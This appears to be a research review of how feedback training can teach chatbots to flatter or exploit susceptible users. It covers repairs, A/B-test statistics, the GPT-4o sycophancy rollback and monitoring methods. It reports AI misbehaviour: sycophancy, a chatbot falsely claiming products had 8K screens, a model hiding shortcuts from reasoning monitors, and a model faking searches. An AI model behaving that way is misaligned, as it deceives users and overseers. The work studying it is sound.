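Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan is also one of Williams's co-authors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic and warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional.

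In both the booking experiment and Google's run, training acted on a sign of bad behaviour that a detector could pick up, and the model moved towards bad behaviour without that sign. But the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings, whereas Google's model kept taking shortcuts and wrote about them less. Google's run also applied a penalty, while most of the vetoes only removed examples. The design that turned vetoed conversations into bad examples is the closest match to Google's run.

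Developers therefore can't use Google's figures to predict how often a filter on user feedback will fail. The figures may not even apply to other models, since Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The amount of training probably matters too. *CoT Monitoring* found that a reward based partly on a monitor of written reasoning could improve a model when the optimisation was light.

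### Rating a reply after its consequences

Filtering discards some of users' ratings and leaves the rest unchanged. Another approach is to change what people know when they rate. Delayed ratings do this, but they take months and many users never answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the consequences and shows them to the rater before asking for a rating.

Let $U(s)$ be how well a decision turns out if the world is in state $s$, for instance if a television does or doesn't have the resolution the buyer needs. A rating at the end of the conversation reflects

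$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after talking to the chatbot. A hindsight rating reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)],$$

where $P$ comes from a model that simulates outcomes without seeing what the chatbot told the user. A false claim can improve $b$ but has no effect on $P$. It may still change what the user buys, but the user then rates the purchase knowing how it turned out. Errors in the simulation add noise, but the chatbot can't increase them by lying.

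In the main test, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Customers scored −1 for buying a product that failed their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product they scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. When the researchers trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customers' average score fell below zero, worse than if they had bought nothing. One of these chatbots told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

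The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
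| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation even though one had served them far worse.

That is strong evidence about ordinary customers and facts they can check, but the study didn't test whether hindsight protects a susceptible minority. In the café case, 90% of susceptible users approve of flattery and 10% approve of frankness. Suppose that seeing the outcome changes the minds of equal shares of those who liked the flattery and those who disliked the frank reply. That share would have to exceed 44% before training stopped favouring flattery for this group. It may not, because some people will regret a failed café and still be grateful for the encouragement.

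Outcomes are also harder to simulate for advice than for shopping. A bad plan sometimes succeeds, so the developer would need to simulate many futures for each conversation, and run each simulation long enough for the harm to appear. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, the harmful choice turned out well at first, so a short simulation would have rewarded the harmful advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple form of hindsight may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

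The chatbot loses little personalisation. It can keep everything it knows about a user, and the ratings can still favour replies that suit that person. A simulation that includes a user's nut allergy would show what happens after a careless recipe, but if the developer leaves the allergy out, that recipe looks as good as any other.

### Hiding the user's profile

A developer could also remove stored profiles and memories from the conversations used in feedback training. This is meant to make susceptible users indistinguishable from everyone else, so that training can't reward a separate policy for them. In the café case, a 2% group that rates as often as others would then be too small for training to favor flattery.

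The evidence for this repair is indirect and not very encouraging. In Williams and colleagues' tests without a profile, users' messages often gave the chatbot enough information to target susceptible users. A developer can delete a profile but can't remove these messages, because the chatbot needs them to reply. In one message, a smoker going through a breakup asks whether a few cigarettes would be so terrible. The matching message from a user who isn't susceptible says that being a good father means quitting permanently.

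Hiding cues more thoroughly may spread the harm to everyone, including people who ask for honesty, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That may still be better than targeted harm, because the harm to each person is smaller and ordinary tests are more likely to detect it.

The developer can still keep memory in the finished product. A chatbot that already knows how to handle allergies could read about one in a user's profile and adapt the recipe. It couldn't learn to do this better from feedback, though, because with the profile hidden during training, a thumbs-down from someone with an allergy would look like a matter of taste. A chatbot trained to respond to needy messages might also respond the same way to a profile that describes someone as dependent, so the developer should test it with the profiles restored.

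### Giving users' ratings less weight

The simplest repair is to let users' ratings count for less beside other rewards, such as annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. Let $w$ be the weight on users' ratings and $1-w$ the weight on the other rewards. If susceptible users give a harmful reply $G$ more reward than a good one, and the other rewards put it $D$ lower, the harmful reply earns more overall only when

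$$w\,G > (1-w)\,D.$$

With $G = 0.8$, as in the café case, and $D = 0.2$, training favours the good reply at any weight below 0.2. But if the other rewards can't detect the harm, $D$ is zero and no positive weight is low enough. A gentle nudge away from booking might be such a case, since the veto model missed it even with explicit instructions.

A penalty for drifting from the original model then becomes the main protection, and it works much better for rare than for common behaviour. The table shows how often the best policy would give the harmful reply to a recognised susceptible user, using the same penalty as the earlier example ($\lambda = 0.1$), with $G = 0.8$ and $D = 0$.

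| Weight on users' ratings | Harmful reply starts at 0.1% | Harmful reply starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 20% |

So a low weight could largely prevent a chatbot from recommending drugs, which a safety-trained model almost never does initially. It would be much less effective against flattery, which chatbots already produce. Han and colleagues' live test is consistent with this, since goodbyes became more common even at a weight of 0.1. Using the signals only to rank candidate replies, as Nie and colleagues do at Meta, also limits their influence but still favors the same kinds of replies.

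A lower weight keeps all the conversations and profiles in the training data, but it reduces every user's influence equally. Most users' mild preferences soon have almost no effect on the chatbot. The person with a nut allergy loses influence too, unless annotators know about the allergy and give the careless recipe a low rating.

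## Reading launch tests when only a few users are affected

A developer's last check before releasing a chatbot is usually an A/B test on a small share of users. Companies mostly judge these tests by averages, which can hide a large change in how the chatbot treats a few people. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

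### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

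Before launch, OpenAI's new model did well on most offline tests, which score replies to a fixed set of prompts. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the model seemed to like it. The only doubts came from hands-on testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good signals from users.

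Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI built many candidates and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

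The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. People immediately complained about the chatbot's absurd flattery. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

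*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in To Vima, reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which had made gains in maths, science and coding but was also sycophantic. GG was probably the baseline in the A/B test. If so, the test compared two sycophantic models.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. It had already said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company had changed how it used feedback, without explaining how, and that it still tracked whether people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent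 staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test will itself optimise a chatbot for retention. HH fits this argument because its users were more likely to return daily, and this counted in its favour.

### No breakdown by user

OpenAI has not published the ratings or the A/B results broken down by user, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a small group gave most of the ratings or accounted for most of the improvement in the test. The case is good evidence that favourable averages can lead a company to overrule warnings from people who have used a model, but it doesn't show that a minority's feedback caused the change. The public complaints suggest that HH flattered people in general, as in the middle column of the café table. OpenAI came closest to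 describing a difference between users when it said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

The reports of serious harm involve few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, and the article describes harm throughout that spring and summer, so most of it probably involved other versions. Cases found by reporters also can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

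In one documented case, a small group of users influenced later models through complaints rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, user protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had directly shaped the next two models, including their personality. By the time GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

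Court cases may eventually reveal more detail. In June 2026, 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

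### Later tests measure harm as well as approval

OpenAI now measures some kinds of harm during A/B tests, which is an improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For GPT-5, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

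Those figures are broken down only by payment plan, so a fall that large could still hide worse treatment of a minority. Suppose an old model flatters everyone in 10% of replies. A new one flatters a susceptible 2% of users in 50% of replies and everyone else in 2%. The overall rate falls to just under 3%, a reduction of 70%.

Rarer harms are harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that A/B estimates for sensitive conversations have "wide error bars". One of the two new models seemed to handle emotional reliance slightly worse than its predecessor in both offline evaluations and the A/B test, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the A/B result. The company released the model and kept investigating.

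OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 people on each version would include only about 70 such users per version, which is why the margins of error are so wide. If the new model doubled the share of them who got a bad reply, from 10% to 20%, the count would rise from 7 people to 14, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 280,000 people on each version.

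It would also need to recognise these conversations. Only about 0.01% of messages show the signs, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce about ten false flags for every real one. Human checks can only partly correct this, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

Offline and live tests can also give different results. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an update with simulated users who made conversations about self-harm deliberately difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%, tripling the failure rate. The company saw no increase in bad replies in its live tests. It released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

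This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025 because the live test measured harm rather than popularity. The new model also did better on the simulated conversations than the May version, which scored 85.2%. But OpenAI gives no margin of error for the live result, so the test may have been too small to detect even a tripling of harm among the few people in danger.

### How an average dilutes a large effect

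*Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on A/B tests, explains that when a new version can affect only some users, its overall effect equals its average effect on those users multiplied by their share of all users. If a new version has learned to exploit a susceptible 2% of users and treats everyone else as before, its overall effect is therefore 2% of its average effect on that group.

| | Old version | New version |
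|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the susceptible 2% | 1% | 80% |
| Harmful replies to everyone else | 1% | 1% |
| **Harmful replies overall** | **1%** | **2.6%** |
| Approval among the susceptible 2% | 60% | 90% |
| Approval among everyone else | 60% | 60% |
| **Approval overall** | **60%** | **60.6%** |

A developer who looks only at approval sees a small improvement of 0.6 percentage points. With 10,000 users on each version and one rating per user, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.7 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. With a million users on each version, the standard error is 0.07 points and the rise is highly significant, so the larger test only makes the developer more confident that the harmful version is an improvement.

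The overall harm rate is a much better warning because it more than doubles, but an imperfect judge can obscure the increase. If the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 5% of good ones, the share of flagged replies rises only from 5.9% to 7.2%. A developer might mistake that for a mild change in tone unless somebody reads the flagged conversations.

### Testing the affected group separately

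An estimate for a 2% subgroup has about seven times the standard error of an estimate for all users, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people and

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.02}} \approx 7.1.$$

In the test with 10,000 users per version, the subgroup has 200 people on each version, and the standard error of the difference in their approval is about 4.9 points. The subgroup's 30-point rise is 50 times as large as the 0.6-point rise among all users. It is about six standard errors, while the rise among all users is less than one standard error of the overall difference.

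Analyzing only the subgroup works poorly when a change affects all users equally. A two-point rise for everyone would be nearly three standard errors in the full test but less than half of one in the subgroup, so developers need both comparisons.

In practice, a developer won't know exactly who is susceptible. Suppose the developer selects 5% of users and this group includes half of the susceptible ones. One in five people in the group is then susceptible, so the 30-point rise among susceptible users becomes a 6-point rise across the group, or about two standard errors. This is weak evidence, but stronger than the overall average provides.

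Another way to find the affected people is to look for conversations in which the two versions would reply differently, which researchers call a triggered analysis. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including users whom a change can't affect dilutes the effect and increases the variance. However, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) finds that including these users can help when a test is still too small and their responses vary little.

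*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every case where the outputs differ takes a lot of resources. This is harder with chatbots because two versions almost never word a reply identically. The developer would have to run both versions on the same opening message and have a judge decide whether the replies differ in substance, for example because one praises the café and the other asks about the rent. The comparison works best for first replies, since what the user writes next depends on which version answered.

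### Choosing groups before the test

The developer should define the groups by what people did before the test, because the new version may change who belongs to them. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 companion-chatbot users spend 200 minutes a day with the chatbot and the rest spend 10. If a new version leads 20 of the light users to spend 70 minutes, and the developer counts anyone above an hour as a heavy user, the average for heavy users falls from 200 minutes to 135, even though nobody has cut back.

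People who used the chatbot heavily in the previous month are a reasonable first group to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes, but the correlation is enough to choose a group for a launch test. Other candidates are people who have often asked about gambling or addiction, people with long stored profiles, and people who have mostly given a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them. An audit of the feedback logs would help identify more groups.

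A rise in approval within a group can still come from flattery or better service, as in the café and nut-allergy cases. When a small group's approval rises far more than everyone else's, someone should read a sample of that group's conversations before counting the rise as a success.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer can also look for small affected groups without naming them in advance by comparing the whole distribution of some measure under the two versions, usually with quantiles. The 99th percentile of daily use, for instance, is the number of minutes that 99% of users stay at or below. If the 20 heavy users double their time, the 99th percentile rises from 200 to 400 minutes, but the 95th stays at 10 because the change is confined to the top 2% of users. The developer therefore has to check percentiles high enough to fall within the affected group.

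This works for minutes, messages, or a judge's average harm score for each user, but not for a single thumbs rating, which has only two values. Harm scores are more useful than minutes or messages because a chatbot can mistreat people who don't use it much.

Estimates of extreme percentiles are imprecise. With 10,000 users on each version, only about 100 lie above the 99th percentile, and the developer's estimate of it could fall anywhere between the true 98.8th and 99.2nd percentiles. When a few people use a product for many hours, those two values can be far apart.

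There is a deeper limitation, too. Each person gets only one version, so the test compares the top 1% of one set of people with the top 1% of another. Two very different changes can produce the same result:

| | Old version | New version, first possibility | New version, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people who were heavy users | 200 minutes | 400 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20 people who were light users | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 minutes |
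| 960 others | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Under both possibilities, 980 people spend 10 minutes and 20 people spend 400, so every quantile is the same. In the first, the heavy users spend more time than before, while in the second they have practically stopped and 20 other people have taken their place. Quantiles could even stay the same between versions if the new version frees 20 people from a habit and gives it to 20 others.

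Splitting the results by earlier use would separate these cases, because former heavy users would average 400 minutes in one and 10 in the other. The developer would still learn only about groups. To conclude that a particular person changed, the developer would have to assume how that person would have behaved with the other version.

### Limits on harm that approval cannot offset

It is safer to set a separate limit on harm for each group that the developer has chosen, such as an increase of at most one percentage point in harmful replies, and to hold back any version that exceeds it. If the developer instead combines approval and harm in one score, a large enough rise in approval can offset any amount of harm.

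The rule should require evidence that harm is below the limit. If it required only that the test show no statistically significant increase in harm, a developer could pass most easily by running a small test. The developer should calculate the largest increase in harm that is consistent with the data (the upper end of a confidence interval) and compare it with the limit.

This requires many users when the group is small. With 200 people from the group on each version and a harm rate of 1%, the standard error of the difference is about one point, so a one-point limit would reject most versions that are no more harmful than the old one. To approve such a version four times out of five, the developer would need about 1,200 people from the group on each version. If the group makes up 2% of users and users are assigned to versions at random, that means 60,000 users per version.

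A live test also harms some of the people in it. In the example with 10,000 users per version, about 160 of the 200 susceptible people on the new version would get harmful replies. It makes sense to first run openings from the group's past conversations through the new model without showing anyone the replies. If a reliable judge finds no harmful replies to 300 randomly chosen openings, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm rate for such openings is below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 harmless replies only about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 harmless replies.

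Replaying openings misses harm that develops over a long conversation. To detect that, the developer needs simulated users or a small live test. But replaying openings would have immediately revealed the problem with the version in the table, because four out of five of its replies to users like those would be harmful.

### False alarms

The more groups and measures a developer checks, the more often something looks wrong by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

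$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A developer can't tell from the size of an apparent effect whether it is real. If the developer compared approval in 20 separate groups, each with 200 people per version, the largest rise would average about nine percentage points even if the new version changed nothing. A group that stands out only after the developer has searched through the results will usually show a smaller effect in a second test.

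The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25% level. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real effect then takes nearly twice as many users. Rare groups may not have that many, so it is better to choose three or four groups in advance for the formal decision and use the results for the others only to decide which to examine more closely. The developer can then repeat the test on new users, read conversations from the group, or monitor it after release if doubt remains.

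If a version must stay within the limits on harm in every group, the developer doesn't need the correction to guard against approving a harmful version, because one that harms gamblers still has to pass the test for gamblers. Adding groups means rejecting more harmless versions. A developer who finds that too many are rejected can collect more data on the group that failed, but dropping the group after seeing its result would defeat the purpose of choosing it beforehand.

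## Monitoring that would catch behaviour aimed at a few users

A chatbot that passes its launch test can still start causing harm later, because its users change and the developer may keep training it on their feedback. The developer therefore has to keep looking for harm after release, including harm to only a few people. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic provide the best public evidence of what such a search can find. They looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs or to choices that go against their own values.

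### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and analysed them with Clio, a tool that lets models classify and summarise conversations without staff reading them. A small model first discarded about 93% of them, such as those about purely technical work. A larger model rated the remaining 110,233 for three dangers: distorting the user's picture of reality, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over the user's decisions. It also rated signs of vulnerability, attachment, dependence and deference to the chatbot.

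Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In these, Claude typically gave emphatic confirmation of something the user already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and the user built on it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorting reality and about 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

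About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the dangers, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The potential for harm mostly rose with the user's vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three dangers. Ratings were lower when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written that "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. This is the café problem in a real product, although nobody knows how the same people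 would have rated a franker reply.

To test whether training would reward such replies, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited them and had Claude write 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of harmful replies among its picks would have grown with the size of the set if the model had favoured them, but it hardly changed. This reward model therefore did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour. That is better than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would lead one to expect, but other parts of training would still have to prevent the harm.

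The study doesn't show that Claude targets anyone. People in a crisis ask different questions from other people, and the researchers did not compare Claude's replies to different users who sent the same message. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they counted conversations, not people. In a check on only 50 conversations, their classifier matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In another check, the first screen discarded 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

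The rates in rated conversations rose over the year to late 2025, most sharply around June. The cause may be a change in Claude, in who rates it, or in what those people are willing to tell it. Anthropic had to use rated conversations for this comparison because it keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time. A developer who wants to follow a trend should keep weekly results from a random sample, even after deleting the conversations.

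### How many people may be at risk

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The two groups partly overlap. With 800 million weekly users, each group would include 1.2 million people. Only 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment, so the rate a developer gets by counting messages is one-fifth of the rate from counting users.

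None of these figures is an estimate of how many users are susceptible. Someone in a crisis may give a harmful reply a thumbs-down, and a cheerful person with a financially ruinous plan to open a café shows no sign of distress.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for signs of emotional use such as pet names or requests for support. Even among these heavy users, most showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that effects on so small a group may not show up in averages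 for the whole platform.

### How many conversations to check

Suppose a share $f$ of conversations contain some harmful behaviour. The probability that $n$ random conversations all miss it is $(1-f)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case therefore requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

If $f$ is 2%, that means 149 conversations, and if it is 0.1%, about 3,000.

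The share of conversations with harmful replies is usually much smaller than the share of susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, they use the chatbot as much as everyone else, and 5% of their conversations are about a topic on which the chatbot exploits them. If it gives a harmful reply in 75% of those conversations, $f$ is 0.075%, and the developer needs about 4,000 conversations to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. A single bad reply looks like an accident, but ten might be enough to notice what the users have in common. To be 95% sure of seeing at least ten, the developer would need about 21,000 conversations.

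Few developers will have people read that many conversations, so a model has to choose which ones people see. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and the model flags 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

Searching where harm is more common makes a larger share of the alerts correct. In a set of conversations where 2% are harmful, 66% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Conversations about relationships or health are an obvious place to start, but the café owner's questions would probably count as business. A random sample from all topics is therefore still necessary, even if readers spend most of their time on the riskier ones.

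### Six checks

No single check covers everything, and researchers have tested few of these checks on behaviour aimed at a minority of users. The table lists them in the order a developer might introduce them.

| Check | When to run it | Main cost | Tested on behaviour aimed at a minority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Before each release | Writing realistic pairs | Yes, in simulation |
| Old and new models on the same real prompts | Before each release | Computing, and access to past conversations | No, only on average rates |
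| Review of the highest-rewarded conversations | In each training round | Skilled readers' time | Partly, in simulation |
| Reward and harm by user group | Every month | Linking conversations to accounts | In a product, for a harmless habit |
| Retraining without a group | After another check finds something | At least two more training runs | Partly, in simulation |
| Delayed outcomes | Continuously | Weeks of waiting, and many dropouts | No |

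### Paired prompts

Any developer can repeat the test in which Williams and colleagues changed only a user's character traits. The developer takes an opening message, writes a second version that differs in one cue, collects replies to both, and compares how often the replies are harmful. If the cue raises the rate from 1% to 40%, 20 replies to each version are usually enough to detect the increase. If it raises the rate from 1% to 5%, the developer needs about 280 replies to each.

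In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first messages of real chats on a large scale at OpenAI, changing only the user's name. Because replies vary by chance, they counted how often the difference between a pair of replies matched a harmful stereotype and subtracted how often it showed the reverse. For gender, the resulting rate was below 0.1% across random English prompts, but this overall figure hid a rate above 2% when an older model was asked to write a story.

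A judge needs to know something about the user to assess whether a reply is safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that advice to highly vulnerable people scored about 3 out of 7 for safety when the evaluation took their circumstances into account. When the prompt included up to five details about the person, the score rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score from an evaluation that ignored those circumstances. In a paired test, the developer can show the judge the vulnerable user's profile with both replies and ask whether each would be safe for that person. Using the same profile for both replies keeps differences between profiles from biasing the comparison.

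The test's main weakness is that it covers only cues somebody has thought of, and the model may rarely infer the user's group from the chosen cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) examined prompts with cues that the user was Black. GPT-5.2 inferred this in 9 to 36% of the prompts that used names, about 10% of those that used dialect, and fewer than 2% of those that relied on earlier conversation. A developer who finds no difference with one cue should try several others before concluding that the model treats both groups alike.

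How a chatbot treats a group of users can also depend on what they ask for. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that simulated users with mental-health problems got more concerning replies than healthy ones making the same kinds of request. Users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got less concerning replies, but not when they sought to depend on the chatbot or were planning something risky. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight companion apps. Of the characters tested at both stages of a suicidal crisis, a young woman got the most harmful replies when she had suicidal thoughts, but the fewest when she was planning to act on them. At the planning stage, an elderly widow got nearly three times as many as the young woman. The conversations were not matched word for word, so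 some of the gap may come from what the characters wrote. Even so, testing only one stage would have given the wrong idea of who was most at risk.

Asking the model whether it treats some users differently is no substitute for monitoring. When Williams and colleagues confronted their chatbot about this, it tended either to end the conversation or to "admit" to tailoring its replies, and neither response is reliable evidence of how it behaves.

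### Old and new models on the same real prompts

A developer who doesn't know which cues to change can test the model on users' past conversations, which already contain a range of cues. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. (Williams and Carroll, who led the experiment with simulated users, also co-wrote this paper.) OpenAI cuts off each conversation after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The evaluation covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

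When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on the categories where both methods were available. It was less good at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst miss was on the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the test set-up differed from the product.

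Another advantage of real prompts is that models seldom mistake them for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test conversations as tests, but only about 5% of real ones. This is a good reason to build paired prompts from real messages too.

The researchers estimated average rates, so their results don't show whether the method would detect behaviour aimed at 2% of users. It should work better if the developer ranks the conversations by how much worse the new reply is than the old one, and reads from the top. If $f$ is 0.075%, 100,000 conversations would contain 75 harmful replies. Someone who read 200 random conversations would probably see none. If the ranking put 60 of the 75 among the top 1,000, someone who read 200 of those would see about 12.

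Models can do some of this reading. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) had two models answer the same 1,000 real prompts, then had another model list the differences, group them and summarise each group. This helps find changes nobody anticipated, but 1,000 prompts are too few to catch a rare one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal workings of models instead, and suggests this method could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

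The comparison, like an A/B test, fails if the old model already exploits the same people. The developer should therefore keep a version from before any training on user feedback and rerun it alongside the latest release each time. Testing one reply at a time also misses harm that builds up over a long conversation, and OpenAI points out that signs of risk can be spread across many messages.

Outside researchers can run a weaker version on public conversations. Using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues were right 64% of the time when they predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

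### The highest-rewarded conversations

Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so the highest-scoring conversations show how the next model is likely to behave. They can also contain far more susceptible users than a random sample. In the earlier calculation, where the method trains on the top sixteenth of conversations, a 2% minority could fill up to 32% of that set. At 32%, a reviewer who read ten random conversations from the set would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one from the minority. Early in training, when the minority's share of the set might be only 1.6%, the reviewer would need to read nearly 190 for a 95% chance.

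Whoever reviews the conversations shouldn't know how the user rated the reply or work for the team whose success depends on the ratings. Reviewing only complaints would miss much of the problem, because users gave a thumbs-up to many of the risky conversations in Anthropic's data.

An automated judge can pick some of the conversations for people to read. People should also read some highly rewarded conversations that the judge did not flag, because such judges often miss subtler harm, as the veto models did. This takes time and often expertise, because a reply that gently discourages someone from seeing a doctor can look kind.

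If users can only give a thumbs up or down, thousands of conversations will tie for the top rating, but the developer can rank them by the reward model's score instead. It also takes little compute to repeat Anthropic's test, which picks the best of 32 replies, on prompts that contain suspected cues. If harmful replies become more common as the number of candidate replies grows, but only when the cue is present, training would probably teach the model to target users who show that cue.

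### Reward and harm by user group

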